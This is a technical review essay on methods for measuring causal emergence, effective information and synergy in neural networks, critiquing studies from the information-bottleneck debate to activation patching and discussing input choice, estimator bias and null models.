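In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent learns by trial and error to increase a reward. Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, trained agents on six tasks, from keeping a pendulum upright to surviving in Crafter, a game like two-dimensional Minecraft. Their measure treats the steps of an episode, which is one attempt at the task, as time. They split a 64-unit hidden layer into two groups, averaged each group and applied ΦID to the two averages with a lag of one step. Their emergence score is the sum of downward causation and causal decoupling.

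Half of the agents had no memory, so their hidden layer at one step could influence the next only through the action, the environment's response and the new observation. The others had a recurrent component. Pigozzi and Levin found no significant difference between the two designs in how emergence related to reward. The measure may therefore mostly reflect the loop formed by the agent and its environment. For example, a walking robot's body moves smoothly, so its observations and hidden activity tend to change smoothly even if the network stores nothing.

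To relate emergence to reward, they reduced the changes in emergence to two numbers and found the direction in which those numbers predicted higher reward. They then compared this direction with the overall change from start to finish, and with the change from each step to the next. Each comparison gives a score of 1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions and 0 for no relation.

For the change from start to finish, Pigozzi and Levin report scores close to 1 on the pendulum and spacecraft-landing tasks. On the three walking tasks, the scores were 0.86 for the two-dimensional robot, 0.49 for the four-legged "ant" and 0.35 for the three-dimensional two-legged robot. The score on Crafter was negative, at −0.95. No task scored above 0.03 for the change from step to step.

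They conclude that emergence follows slow changes in learning, while individual steps are noisy or cancel out. The two sets of scores are compatible, since a small steady drift can determine where a trajectory ends even if random movement dominates each step. But it isn't clear what timescale the scores cover. The paper defines the length of the trajectory as the length of an episode, yet interprets the scores as evidence about learning over a whole run. In two dimensions, a random direction has an average absolute score of 0.64 against any fixed one, so individual scores of 0.35 or 0.49 would mean little. The emergence scores did exceed those for random projections, but they did not differ significantly from those for standard measures such as entropy and autocorrelation.

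The researchers also tried to predict an agent's final reward from the first fifth of training. Emergence predicted it better than any single standard measure on all six tasks. The standard measures combined beat emergence on four tasks, tied on one and lost on one. Adding emergence to the full set improved the prediction on three tasks and did not worsen it on the other three. Emergence is a useful compact summary of how an agent's activity changes, and on some tasks it adds information the standard measures lack.

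## Choosing the inputs: randomised activations against natural ones

The reservoir and reinforcement-learning studies recorded networks while they ran on data. To compute EI, researchers instead replace a layer's activations with random noise. The advantage is that any information in the next layer must have come from the noise. But the noise may create off-manifold activations, which no real input would produce.

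### EI during training

In *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020) measured EI layer by layer while small classifiers learned two standard tasks.

| | Iris | Reduced MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Sort flowers into three species from four measurements | Recognise handwritten digits from 0 to 4 |
| Neurons in each layer | 4, 5, 5, 3 | 25, 6, 6, 5 |
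| Length of training | 4,000 epochs | 500 epochs |
| Runs | 3 | 3 |

They shrank the MNIST images from 28 × 28 pixels to 5 × 5 and dropped half the digits to make EI feasible to compute. The main networks used sigmoid neurons, whose activations lie between 0 and 1. To measure a layer, they set all its neurons to independent random values ten million times and recorded the next layer's response. They then sorted every neuron's activations into equal bins and calculated the mutual information between the joint binned states of the two layers.

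For a single connection between sigmoid neurons, EI peaks at a weight of about 2.7. A much larger weight pushes the receiving neuron close to 1 for most inputs, so the connection transmits less information. The largest weights in a network therefore don't necessarily have the most influence.

Marrow and colleagues split a layer's EI into sensitivity and degeneracy. Sensitivity is the sum of the EI of every connection, each taken as if it were the only one. Degeneracy is sensitivity minus EI, and they interpret it as the information lost because connections overlap. (Hoel's earlier formula uses the same word for a different quantity.) Suppose an on-off unit computes A OR B. Without B, the output copies A, so A's connection has an EI of 1 bit. The same is true of B's, so sensitivity is 2 bits. If both inputs vary at random, EI is 0.811 bits, so degeneracy is 1.189 bits. Interpreting degeneracy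 as a loss doesn't always work, because it can be negative. An AND unit never switches on with only one input connected, so its sensitivity is 0 and its degeneracy is −0.811 bits.

Plotting degeneracy against sensitivity gives a plot called the causal plane, where each layer is a point that moves during training. EI is zero on the diagonal and constant along any line parallel to it.

They found that EI changed most when the loss was falling fastest, and was mostly flat when the networks began to overfit. Hidden and output layers often gained sensitivity first and degeneracy later. The layers of the MNIST networks changed more than those of the Iris networks and ended up more different from one another. Networks with other activation functions behaved in broadly similar ways.

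Marrow and colleagues suggest that this differentiation between layers helps networks generalise, but their evidence is thin. Weights also change most when the loss falls fastest, so almost any quantity computed from them would show the same pattern. During overfitting, EI hardly changed while generalisation worsened relative to training performance, which fits the hypothesis poorly. The two tasks also differed in input width and training length, and three runs of each can't separate the effects of these differences from those of task difficulty.

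Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. An MNIST network with five hidden layers became as accurate as the original, although all five layers barely moved in the causal plane. They call the extra layers redundant, but this kind of network has no skip connections, so each hidden layer has to pass on everything the answer depends on. A network can evidently learn the task without much movement in the plane.

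Marrow and colleagues showed that the causal structure of a layer, as measured by EI, changes during training. These results are not evidence of causal emergence, because they computed EI only at the scale of single neurons and never compared it with the EI of a coarser description.

### Feedforward integrated information

They also wanted to know how much of a layer's effect comes from its neurons acting together. For this they defined *EI*<sub>parts</sub>, which adds up the information that each neuron *i* in one layer carries about each neuron *j* in the next while noise drives the whole first layer:

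$$\phi_{\text{feedforward}} = EI - EI_{\text{parts}} \qquad EI_{\text{parts}} = \sum_{i,j} I(i;j)$$

For the OR unit, each input carries 0.311 bits about the output, so *EI*<sub>parts</sub> is 0.623 bits and φ is 0.189 bits. With a single output neuron, φ equals the interventional synergy of Yang and colleagues, which is never negative.

With several output neurons, φ can be negative. Marrow and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that the joint effects are mostly noisy, but there is a simpler cause. Suppose one input neuron holds a random bit and two output neurons copy it. EI is 1 bit, *EI*<sub>parts</sub> counts the same bit twice, and φ is −1. Nothing in this circuit is noisy, and no neurons act jointly. (It is also an exception to their statement that EI and *EI*<sub>parts</sub> agree whenever each neuron receives only one connection.)

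The MNIST networks developed higher φ than the Iris networks, and Marrow and colleagues conclude that the harder task requires more joint effects. Another possible explanation is that the output neurons of the MNIST layers repeat each other less. A researcher could test this by computing the synergistic information the inputs carry about the whole next layer, and reporting the double counting across outputs separately.

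### Why the layers were so small

Six neurons with 8 bins each have 8⁶ = 262,144 joint states. Ten million samples cover each state about 38 times on average, which is enough for a reasonable estimate. Ten neurons have about a billion joint states, so the same number of samples would miss most of them.

The MNIST input layer has 25 neurons and therefore about 4 × 10²² joint states at 8 bins per neuron. In ten million samples, practically no input pattern occurs twice. With a direct count, each input pattern then appears to always produce the one output recorded for it, so the EI estimate is just the entropy of the output layer. The supplement to the study's preprint tests how many samples EI needs, and shows the estimates levelling off by ten million only for layers up to six neurons wide. The EI figures for the MNIST input layer are therefore doubtful.

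The closest follow-up on larger networks, *On Causal Inference for Data-free Structured Pruning* (Ferianc, Sankaran and colleagues, 2021), avoids joint states. Ferianc and colleagues wanted to find neurons that could be deleted without access to the training data. They used two image tasks, small colour photographs and house numbers, and networks of up to three hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer. They fed 5,000 samples of Gaussian noise into the network's input, let it run through all the layers, and measured the information between pairs of connected neurons. Then they deleted the neurons with the lowest total information.

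Error rose less than with competing methods, although Ferianc and colleagues describe the improvement as marginal. The method did worse on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images. The researchers attribute this to the many zero pixels in these images, which make the inputs very different from Gaussian noise. The method also did worse in deeper networks. As a measure of importance, it can miss inputs that matter, because a sum over pairs gives both inputs of an XOR unit a score of zero.

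Another way to handle larger networks is to replace counting with a formula. Yang and colleagues treated a network's output as the centre of a Gaussian distribution whose spread is the network's typical error, and assumed inputs were uniform between −*L* and *L* for a very large *L*. EI then depends on *L*, and if the network is roughly linear, doubling *L* adds about one bit per dimension. Dividing by the number of dimensions makes comparisons between descriptions fairer, but the absolute figure still can't be interpreted without the range. The same problem affects any neuron without an upper limit on its activation, since no distribution can make infinitely many equal-sized bins equally likely.

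In their later work on synergy, Yang and colleagues applied EI to a network trained to forecast air quality. They used the network as a substitute for the atmosphere to study how pollution at one monitoring station affects another. They didn't study how the network's own neurons interact.

### Patterns that never occur

Suppose a unit computes A AND B, and on real data its inputs are always 00 or 11, equally often. The output is then 0 and 1 equally often, so the inputs carry 1 bit of information about it. If a researcher randomises the inputs so that all four pairs are equally likely, they carry only 0.811 bits, and half of the weight falls on 01 and 10, which never occur in the real data.

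The gap grows quickly with the number of inputs. Let the unit switch on only if all *d* inputs are on, and let the data contain only the all-off and all-on patterns:

| Inputs (*d*) | Natural inputs (bits) | Randomised inputs (bits) | Weight on patterns that never occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.811 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.201 | 93.8% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.011 | 99.8% |
| 20 | 1 | 0.00002 | 99.9998% |

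With twenty inputs, EI is practically zero for a unit that passes on a full bit every time the network runs.

Randomising can also make the figure too high. It raises the figure from 0 bits to 1 for the XOR gate whose inputs always agree in real use. No general correction converts one figure into the other.

Synergy minus redundancy is the same under every redundancy rule, but it too depends on the inputs. On the real data for the two-input AND unit, either input alone determines the output, so redundancy is 1 bit and synergy is 0 under every non-negative rule. With randomised inputs, synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.189 bits.

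### Does generalisation justify the noise?

Marrow and colleagues chose noise because a network that generalises works on inputs it has never seen. They argue that its ability to generalise must therefore depend on something that stays the same across datasets, such as its causal structure, rather than on information measured on one dataset. They describe maximum-entropy noise as an unbiased sample of the possible states, which shows how the network transmits data from outside the training distribution. The idea goes back to the origins of the measure. *An information integration theory of consciousness* uses noise to cover all the effects a source could have on its target, whether or not they occur in practice.

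Natural inputs also have a weakness. *A Synergistic Perspective on Multivariate Computation and Causality in Complex Systems* points out that joint mutual information isn't a causal measure, even when it is calculated from past to future. Yuan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that EI is relevant to generalisation, reporting that a system trained to maximise EI generalises better than alternatives. However, that system learned a coarse model of outside data, so we can infer little from the result about noise inside a layer of an ordinary classifier.

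The argument is flawed because "unseen" covers two different cases. A new photograph may produce a pattern in a hidden layer that never occurred during training, and it is reasonable to ask how the network would respond. Other patterns can't arise from any photograph, because the earlier layers can't produce them. If two neurons in the AND example compute the same function of the image, no image will give 01 or 10, so the next layer's response to 01 has no bearing on generalisation.

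When a layer is wider than the one before it, most of its activation patterns are unreachable. The first hidden layer of the Iris network has five neurons but only four inputs, so its reachable states form a surface of at most four dimensions inside a five-dimensional cube. A random point in the cube has zero probability of lying exactly on that surface. Binning reduces this problem because any bin the surface passes through counts as reachable, but it would hardly help in a layer of 1,000 neurons with 100 inputs.

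One could also drop the claim that the noise represents anything. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* calls the intervention an "imaginary operation" for calculating EI, with no physical meaning. This position is consistent, and it makes EI a convention for comparing mechanisms on equal terms. But then one can't infer from a change in EI during training alone how the network handles real inputs, seen or unseen.

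### Evidence from patching and ablation

Interpretability researchers have met a different form of the same problem in activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the method as overwriting some of a model's activations with ones saved from a run on another input and observing how the output changes. The inserted values all come from a real run, but the patched model may have a combination of activations that no real input would produce.

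Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple proof that combining natural values of individual neurons can produce unnatural activity. If the natural activity of two neurons fills a disc of radius *r*, taking the first neuron's value from the point (*r*, 0) and the second's from (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is about 1.41*r* from the centre and therefore outside the disc. The same happens for every shape except a box whose sides line up with the neurons' axes. Using independent noise amounts to assuming that the natural activity fills such a box. If the natural activity of ten neurons filled a ball, 99.75% of the box around it would lie outside the ball.

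Grant and colleagues also compared natural and altered activations for three common kinds of intervention in real models, and found a measurable shift in each. They don't conclude that this makes the interventions invalid. A shift is harmless to claims about a model's output if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. It is pernicious if it activates pathways the model doesn't normally use, or changes behaviour the researcher isn't checking.

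Randomising the inputs can make a dormant pathway add synergy to the measurement. Suppose a unit computes A XOR D, where D is 0 on every real input. On real inputs the unit copies A, so A alone carries 1 bit about the output. If the researcher randomises both inputs, A alone carries no information, and the full bit becomes synergy between A and D. The mechanism does contain this synergy, but the network never uses it on real inputs.

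Ablation experiments indicate how large such distortions can be. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which replacing a component's output can hurt a model. It deletes information about the input, and it may insert false information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage. That constant carries no information about the input, so if another replacement that is independent of the input does more damage, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

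They tested this on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zeros, 33.0% as much as using the component's average output, and 17.7% as much as using its output on a random other input. So even real activations from other inputs did harm mostly by misleading the rest of the model. Not all of this harm is an off-manifold effect, because a false but ordinary signal also counts as spoofing.

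Zeros seem to be a particularly bad choice. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried to reduce a model to the components that a task needs. More components seemed necessary when the researchers replaced the others with zeros than when they used averages. Their explanation is that zeroing even an irrelevant component can push relevant ones in later layers out of their normal range. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also reports evidence of such out-of-distribution behaviour, but calls it tentative.

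The most direct evidence about noise comes from Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They changed activations in an early layer of GPT-2 small in small steps and measured the effect on the final layer. Real activations sat on plateaus, where a small change hardly affected the final layer. Random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations had much less distinct plateaus. A researcher who measures GPT-2's response around random points would therefore probably overestimate how well the model passes on small differences between real activations.

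### Other ways to choose the inputs

The alternatives all keep the intervention but change which patterns it uses. Take the AND unit again, now with data that contain 00 nine times in ten and 11 otherwise:

| How the researcher sets A and B | Information about the output (bits) | Weight on 01 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All four patterns equally often | 0.811 | 50% |
| Each input resampled separately from the data | 0.081 | 18% |
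| Whole patterns resampled from the data | 0.469 | 0 |
| Gaussian noise with the data's mean and covariance, rounded to 0 or 1 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Observed patterns, reweighted to be equally likely | 1 | 0 |

Resampling whole patterns is the simplest way to stay on the manifold. The researcher records the layer's state on many inputs, then sets the layer to one of these states at random. If she sets an entire layer that is the only route to the next one, she gets the same value as she would by observation. Setting only some of the units makes a difference because it breaks their link with the rest of the network. But it also creates new combinations of activations, and Li and Janson found a lot of spoofing in these.

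The choice of dataset also affects what information is measured. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that resampling and averaging remove only what varies across the chosen examples. If every prompt is an English sentence, the model's representation of the language as English stays in place and contributes nothing to the measurement.

Noise matched to the data's covariance is useful when recordings are scarce or the researcher needs smooth variation. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) show in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that matching the covariance can change a result. Earlier work had found that sparse autoencoder errors disturbed GPT-2 far more than random changes of the same size, and had called this pathological. Those random changes were equally large in all directions on average, unlike real activations. When Lee and Heimersheim used matched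 noise instead, most of the difference disappeared, although the result varied between layers. Matched noise also affected the model's output almost as much as differences between real activations did.

Covariance only describes pairs, however, which is a serious limitation for studying synergy. Suppose three on-off units always contain an even number of ones, so the patterns 000, 011, 101 and 110 occur equally often. Every pair of units is independent, and the covariance is the same as for three unrelated coin flips. If matched noise were rounded to 0 or 1, half the samples would have an odd number of ones. Matched noise also fails to reproduce the plateaus in GPT-2.

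Reweighting is the closest to the original idea of EI. It gives every pattern that occurs in the data the same weight, so the result no longer depends on how common each one is. However, it makes the effective sample much smaller. If 990 of 1,000 recordings are 00 and 10 are 11, equal weighting makes the estimate about as reliable as one from 40 equally weighted recordings. Reweighting also can't add reachable patterns that are missing from the data. To include these, the researcher could randomise the network's input rather than a hidden layer, as Ferianc and colleagues do. The images may be unnatural, but the network can produce every hidden pattern that results.

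All of these methods can leave the units correlated, but the simple synergy formula of Yang and colleagues requires independent sources. If the researcher resamples whole patterns for the AND unit with two equally common patterns, the formula gives a synergy of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit. The researcher then needs a full decomposition with a redundancy rule.

Even so, resampling whole activation patterns is a better default than using maximum-entropy noise for claims about what a trained network does. A paper can also report the figure obtained with noise if the comparison is of interest.

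Whichever method a study uses, it should check how far the altered activations are from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining models that score other models' answers, automates this check. It fits a Gaussian to each component's natural activations and measures every altered activation's Mahalanobis distance, its distance from the mean in units of the natural spread. It flags distances above 2, and treats a flagged activation as pernicious if patching it produces at least a tenth of the original effect.

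The default threshold works only for components with very few dimensions. About 5% of natural Gaussian activations lie more than 2 units from the mean in one dimension, but 95% do in ten dimensions, so the check would flag almost everything. A researcher can instead set the threshold at, say, the 95th percentile of distances for held-out natural activations, and flag only the altered activations that lie beyond it.

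## Estimating information and ruling out artefacts

After choosing the measure, units, time axis and inputs, a researcher still has to estimate information from the recorded activations, and a poor method can produce a spurious finding. The best-known case is the dispute over the information bottleneck, which concerned ordinary mutual information between a network's input and its layers. That quantity is easier to estimate than synergy.

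### A theory of what layers should forget

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed describing a layer *T* of a classifier by two numbers: its information about the input *X* and its information about the correct label *Y*. A good layer keeps what is relevant to the label and discards the rest, so it minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

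where β sets how many bits about the input one bit about the label is worth.

Tishby and Zaslavsky expected this compression to help because of a bound on estimation error. With *n* training examples, the error in estimating the label information is at most proportional to *K*/√*n*, where *K* is the number of states the layer effectively uses, roughly 2 to the power *I(X;T)*. Discarding one bit about the input halves *K*, so a quarter of the examples give the same bound. They concluded that compression is necessary for generalisation.

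That conclusion is too strong, because a network can do much better than a worst-case guarantee. If a layer keeps 12 bits about the input and there are two labels, the bound (ignoring its constant) requires about 6.7 billion examples to reduce the error to 0.1 bits.

### Fitting, then compression

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested the idea on a small network that took 12 binary values, which allow 4,096 patterns, and gave a yes-or-no answer. The layers had 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. Nearly all used the tanh function, which squeezes any total to between −1 and 1 and flattens at both ends. They trained 50 copies from different starting weights, sorted every activation into 30 equal bins, and calculated mutual information from the binned values.

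For the first few hundred epochs, the layers gained information about the label. Over the next several thousand, they slowly lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second phase compression and attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of examples. Once the error is small, the updates are mostly noise. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that the resulting random drift erases irrelevant detail, and they believed that this largely explains why deep networks don't overfit.

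One of their own results fits this poorly. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed information about the label, and they attributed the overfitting largely to compression.

### Twelve bits at every epoch

The network adds no noise to its activations, and tanh gives different outputs for different weighted sums. For almost any choice of weights, the 4,096 inputs therefore produce 4,096 distinct patterns in every layer, even one with two neurons. The exact pattern identifies the input, so each layer carries log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits about it before, during and after training.

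Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the reported rise and fall must be estimation error. When they repeated the measurement with smaller and smaller bins, the curves converged on the constant. With 30 bins per neuron, a two-neuron layer has 900 joint bins, so its estimate can't exceed 9.8 bits.

A single neuron can reproduce the effect. Suppose it receives one of eight equally likely inputs (−4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 or 4) and multiplies it by a weight that grows during training. With tanh, the activation always carries 3 bits about the input. With ReLU, which turns negative values into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, it carries 2 bits. The bins for ReLU run from 0 to the largest activation, 20.

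| Weight | tanh, 30 bins | tanh, 30,000 bins | ReLU, 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.81 | 2 |
| True value at every weight | 3 | 3 | 2 |

With 30 bins and tanh, the estimate first rises as the activations spread out, then falls as they collect in the two end bins. Finer bins only delay this drop. With ReLU, the estimate does not fall, because large activations keep moving apart.

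### The replication with ReLU

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern in full networks in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, updated from a 2018 conference paper). Using the original code, they reproduced the two phases with tanh. When they switched the neurons to ReLU, information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. A larger network trained on MNIST digits showed the same contrast between tanh and ReLU, even with a smoother estimator in place of the bins. A nearest-neighbour estimator also gave similar results.

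A better estimator can't solve this problem, because a layer's exact information about a continuous input is infinite. Every finite estimate assumes a limit on precision, from either bins or noise assumed for the analysis, that the network itself doesn't have. The choice of limit is also arbitrary. Doubling the weights into one layer of a linear network and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but if the assumed noise stays fixed, the layer's measured information about the input rises by about one bit per dimension.

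Saxe and colleagues also tested whether the randomness of small batches causes compression. Networks compressed about as much when every update used the whole training set, so this randomness can't be the main cause. They also found no evident causal link between compression and generalisation, since some networks generalised without compressing and others compressed without generalising. When they gave a network some inputs that were irrelevant to the task, it did lose information about those inputs, but while it was learning the task, not in a later phase.

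### What the bins had measured

Goldfeld and colleagues added a little Gaussian noise to each hidden neuron, which makes the true information finite, and built an estimator with proven error bounds for this case. On the original task, information about the input rose while the activation patterns spread out and fell when patterns from the same class clustered together. The binned estimates tracked the same clustering, so Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had found a real change in the geometry of the activations but described it as a loss of information.

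Clustering was not necessary for good performance. A version of the network trained to keep its weight matrices close to orthonormal showed almost no compression and reached 98% test accuracy, against 97% for the version that compressed. The difference is small, but one network that generalises without compressing is enough to refute the claim that compression is necessary. In the network that compressed, test loss began to rise around epoch 3,200, while two layers were still compressing.

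Binning was useless in a larger image network. Even with two bins per neuron, nearly all of the 10,000 test images fell into separate joint bins, so the information estimate stayed at its maximum in every layer throughout training. Clustering was still visible in single neurons and in the distances between images.

### The defence, and what remains of the theory

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby anticipated part of the objection. In a passage on "the crucial role of noise", they accept that mutual information can't distinguish a simple deterministic function from a complicated one. They therefore treat a neuron's output as a probability, which makes the network random by definition. This is consistent, but Saxe and colleagues reply that the networks had no such noise in training or testing, so it is unclear whether robustness to it matters for generalisation. A 2018 version of *Opening the Black Box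 of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, which Schwartz-Ziv included in his 2022 thesis, still describes fast fitting followed by slow compression.

The noisy networks support the theory in one respect, by showing that compression can be real when a network has noise. Goldfeld and colleagues also built a tiny network that compresses with a function that never flattens out, which contradicts the view that compression requires saturation. They did not find a general law that training compresses or that compression produces generalisation.

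The idea remains in use. In their 2026 reservoir study, Rajpal and Goodman credit it with advances in several training methods, but also list criticisms, including that networks can generalise without compressing and that the theory can require impractically many examples. They also calculate their own bottleneck loss and report that it was lower in trained networks with higher Ψ.

One term in that loss is the information between the reservoir's state and the three-number summary of the bottleneck. Because the summary is an exact linear function of the state, this information is again infinite under the paper's formula. Any finite value must come from rounding or from some adjustment to the calculation, and the reported link with Ψ is hard to interpret without knowing which.

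### Why synergy is harder still

The bottleneck researchers at least knew the true distribution of their 4,096 inputs, but a researcher who measures synergy usually has only samples. Two sources together have more possible states than either alone, so each joint state gets fewer samples. Chance patterns therefore inflate the estimated information from both sources together more than the estimate from either alone, and most of that error ends up in the synergy estimate.

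Suppose two sources and a target are completely unrelated, each has *m* equally likely levels, and the researcher counts *N* samples directly. The apparent excess of synergy over redundancy is then about

$$\frac{(m-1)^3}{2N \ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

With 10,000 samples, this gives:

| Levels per variable | One source about the target (bits) | Both sources (bits) | Synergy minus redundancy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
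| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.0006 | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |
| 8 | 0.0035 | 0.0318 | 0.0247 |

The correct value is 0 everywhere, but with eight levels and only 1,000 samples, the false excess reaches about 0.3 bits. No choice of redundancy rule removes it. The same bias is why Marrow and colleagues, who binned activations in their EI study, needed so many samples.

The bias in Ψ goes the other way. With 1,000 samples and 500 unrelated units, Ψ subtracts about 0.0007 bits of chance information 500 times and comes out about 0.36 bits too low. This makes a positive Ψ safer, but a difference in the number of recordings from two networks can look like a difference in emergence. Sas and colleagues note that the bias in a redundancy estimate is about as large as the bias in the mutual informations used to compute it. But their first correction to Ψ multiplies the redundancy by *n* − 1, so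 with 500 units an error of 0.001 bits becomes about half a bit.

### Gaussian, copula and nearest-neighbour estimators

Activations are continuous, so a researcher has to bin them or use an estimator designed for continuous data. The cheapest option is to assume that all the variables are jointly Gaussian. Mutual information then depends only on their covariance matrices:

$$I(A;B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{|\Sigma_A|\,|\Sigma_B|}{|\Sigma_{AB}|}$$

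The bars denote determinants. For two single variables with correlation ρ, the formula reduces to −½ log₂(1 − ρ²). It works with hundreds of units and moderate amounts of data, but as Rajpal and Goodman acknowledge, it detects only linear dependence. For an XOR gate, the covariance between each input and the output is zero, so the formula returns zero for both information and synergy.

The formula can also produce false emergence. For example, suppose a single unit *X* drifts slowly, with a Gaussian distribution and a correlation of 0.95 between consecutive steps, and *V* is its square. *X* determines *V* completely, so the true Ψ can't be positive. But *X* has zero correlation with the next value of *V*, because large positive and large negative values of *X* both lead to a large *V*. The formula therefore assigns *X* zero information about the next *V*. It assigns *V* 1.2 bits about its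 own future, so Ψ appears to be 1.2 bits in a system with one part. This example supports a warning from Riedl and Rosas that a positive Ψ with a vanishing sum over the units may reflect the macro-variable and not synergy. A vanishing sum can also be correct, as it is for a persistent parity, so the researcher should repeat the calculation with an estimator that detects nonlinear dependence.

A Gaussian copula estimator replaces each variable's values with their ranks, converts the ranks to the values a Gaussian variable would have at those ranks, and then applies the formula. This rescaling doesn't change the true mutual information, and it prevents a few tokens with very large activations from dominating the covariance. However, the estimator still misses XOR and gives a false Ψ for the squared unit.

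Nearest-neighbour estimators make no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For each sample, the researcher finds the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour on both variables together, then counts the samples within that distance on each variable separately. If those counts are typically *n<sub>x</sub>* and *n<sub>y</sub>*, the information is roughly log₂(*Nk*/*n<sub>x</sub>n<sub>y</sub>*), where *N* is the total number of samples. With 1,000 samples and *k* = 4, unrelated variables give counts of about 63 each and an estimate close to 0. If one variable almost determines the other, the counts are only about 4 each and the estimate is about 8 bits.

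This method can detect nonlinear dependence, but it needs many samples, and in high dimensions the nearest neighbours are hardly nearer than the other points. In a noiseless network, it also has a form of the bottleneck problem, because the true value is infinite and the 8-bit estimate results from the number of samples.

### Correcting the bias

The simplest correction subtracts the expected error, using a formula like the one above. This works when each joint state has several samples. For sparser counts, Riedl and Rosas suggest methods such as the Nemenman–Shafee–Bialek estimator, which averages over many possible distributions instead of using the observed frequencies directly.

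With most estimators, you can check the result by repeating the calculation on half of the data. If the error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, halving the data doubles it. Suppose the estimated synergy is 0.30 bits on all the data and 0.35 bits on half. The error on all the data is then about 0.05 bits, and the corrected estimate is 0.25 bits. If the estimate changes irregularly as the sample shrinks, there are too few data for any correction.

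Riedl and Rosas warn that differences in the entropy of the sources can be mistaken for differences in synergy. To compare conditions, they recommend either dividing synergy by the target's entropy or the total information, or comparing ranks. They also recommend building a separate null model for each condition.

### What to shuffle

Researchers use a null model to measure how much synergy the same estimator returns when there is none. In a row-shuffled null, they randomly reassign the target values among the samples. This preserves how often each value occurs but destroys every relationship between sources and target, so it suits independent samples, such as separate images.

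Shuffling rows is the wrong choice for a time series because it removes the resemblance between neighbouring values. If two unrelated units each have a correlation of 0.95 from one token to the next, 1,000 tokens are equivalent to only about 50 independent samples for estimating the correlation between the units. The units appear to share about 0.014 bits, compared with 0.0007 bits in the row-shuffled data. A test against the shuffled data at the 5% significance level would wrongly identify roughly two-thirds of such pairs as related.

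Riedl and Rosas call for block-shuffled nulls, made by shuffling whole stretches of the series while keeping the order within each stretch. The blocks must be much longer than the time over which a unit's activity stays correlated with itself. For a language model, a whole response is a natural block. The researcher can pair one unit's activity in one response with another unit's activity in a different response, which also preserves any trend that depends on position in the text.

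Shuffling the units separately is particularly important for ΦID with MMI. Suppose two units never interact, and each holds an independent random bit throughout a response. Under MMI, their Syn→Syn is still 2 bits. (Four other terms are −1 bit each, which keeps the total correct.) If the researcher shuffles individual tokens across responses, the figure falls to about 0, so the real data appear to contain 2 bits of genuine synergy. If she instead pairs one unit's activity over a whole response with the other unit's activity from a different response, the null also gives 2 bits, so the units' separate memories account for all of it.

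An estimate above the null is evidence against that null, but an estimate that doesn't exceed it may only mean that there was too little data. Exceeding a null also rules out only explanations based on what the shuffling preserved, so a paper should state what the shuffling preserved and what it destroyed.

### Reporting rules and known answers

Riedl and Rosas collect fourteen reporting rules for claims of synergy, covering the claim, the modelling choices, the comparison and the software. Several of these rules would have exposed the bottleneck problem early, including those to state how continuous values were divided into levels and to compare the number of samples with the number of possible states. Riedl and Rosas also want researchers to try at least one alternative choice of unit and of target, and to report results at more than one lag. They present the rules as questions researchers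 should be able to answer about their claims, and accept departures if the researcher gives a reason.

The most useful rule may be to run the whole procedure on data with a known answer. They name four tests, COPY, XOR, AND and UNQ (for unique information). A natural set of definitions uses fair bits:

| Test | Sources and target | Correct answer (bits) | Gaussian formula with MMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
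| COPY | Both sources and the target hold the same bit | Redundancy 1 | Redundancy infinite |
| XOR | The target is the parity of two independent bits | Synergy 1 | Synergy 0 |
| AND | The target is 1 only if two independent bits are both 1 | Redundancy 0.311, synergy 0.5 under MMI or BROJA | Redundancy 0.292, synergy 0.5 |
| UNQ | The target records two independent bits | Unique 1 from each source under BROJA; redundancy 1 and synergy 1 under MMI | Redundancy infinite, synergy undefined |

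The Gaussian formula does almost perfectly on AND and fails the other three tests, so a researcher who tested only AND would trust it too much. To test a procedure meant for continuous activations, she should add as much noise as she expects in the recordings and calculate the correct answers for the noisy versions. She should also use as many samples as the real study, since a procedure that works with a million samples may fail with a thousand.

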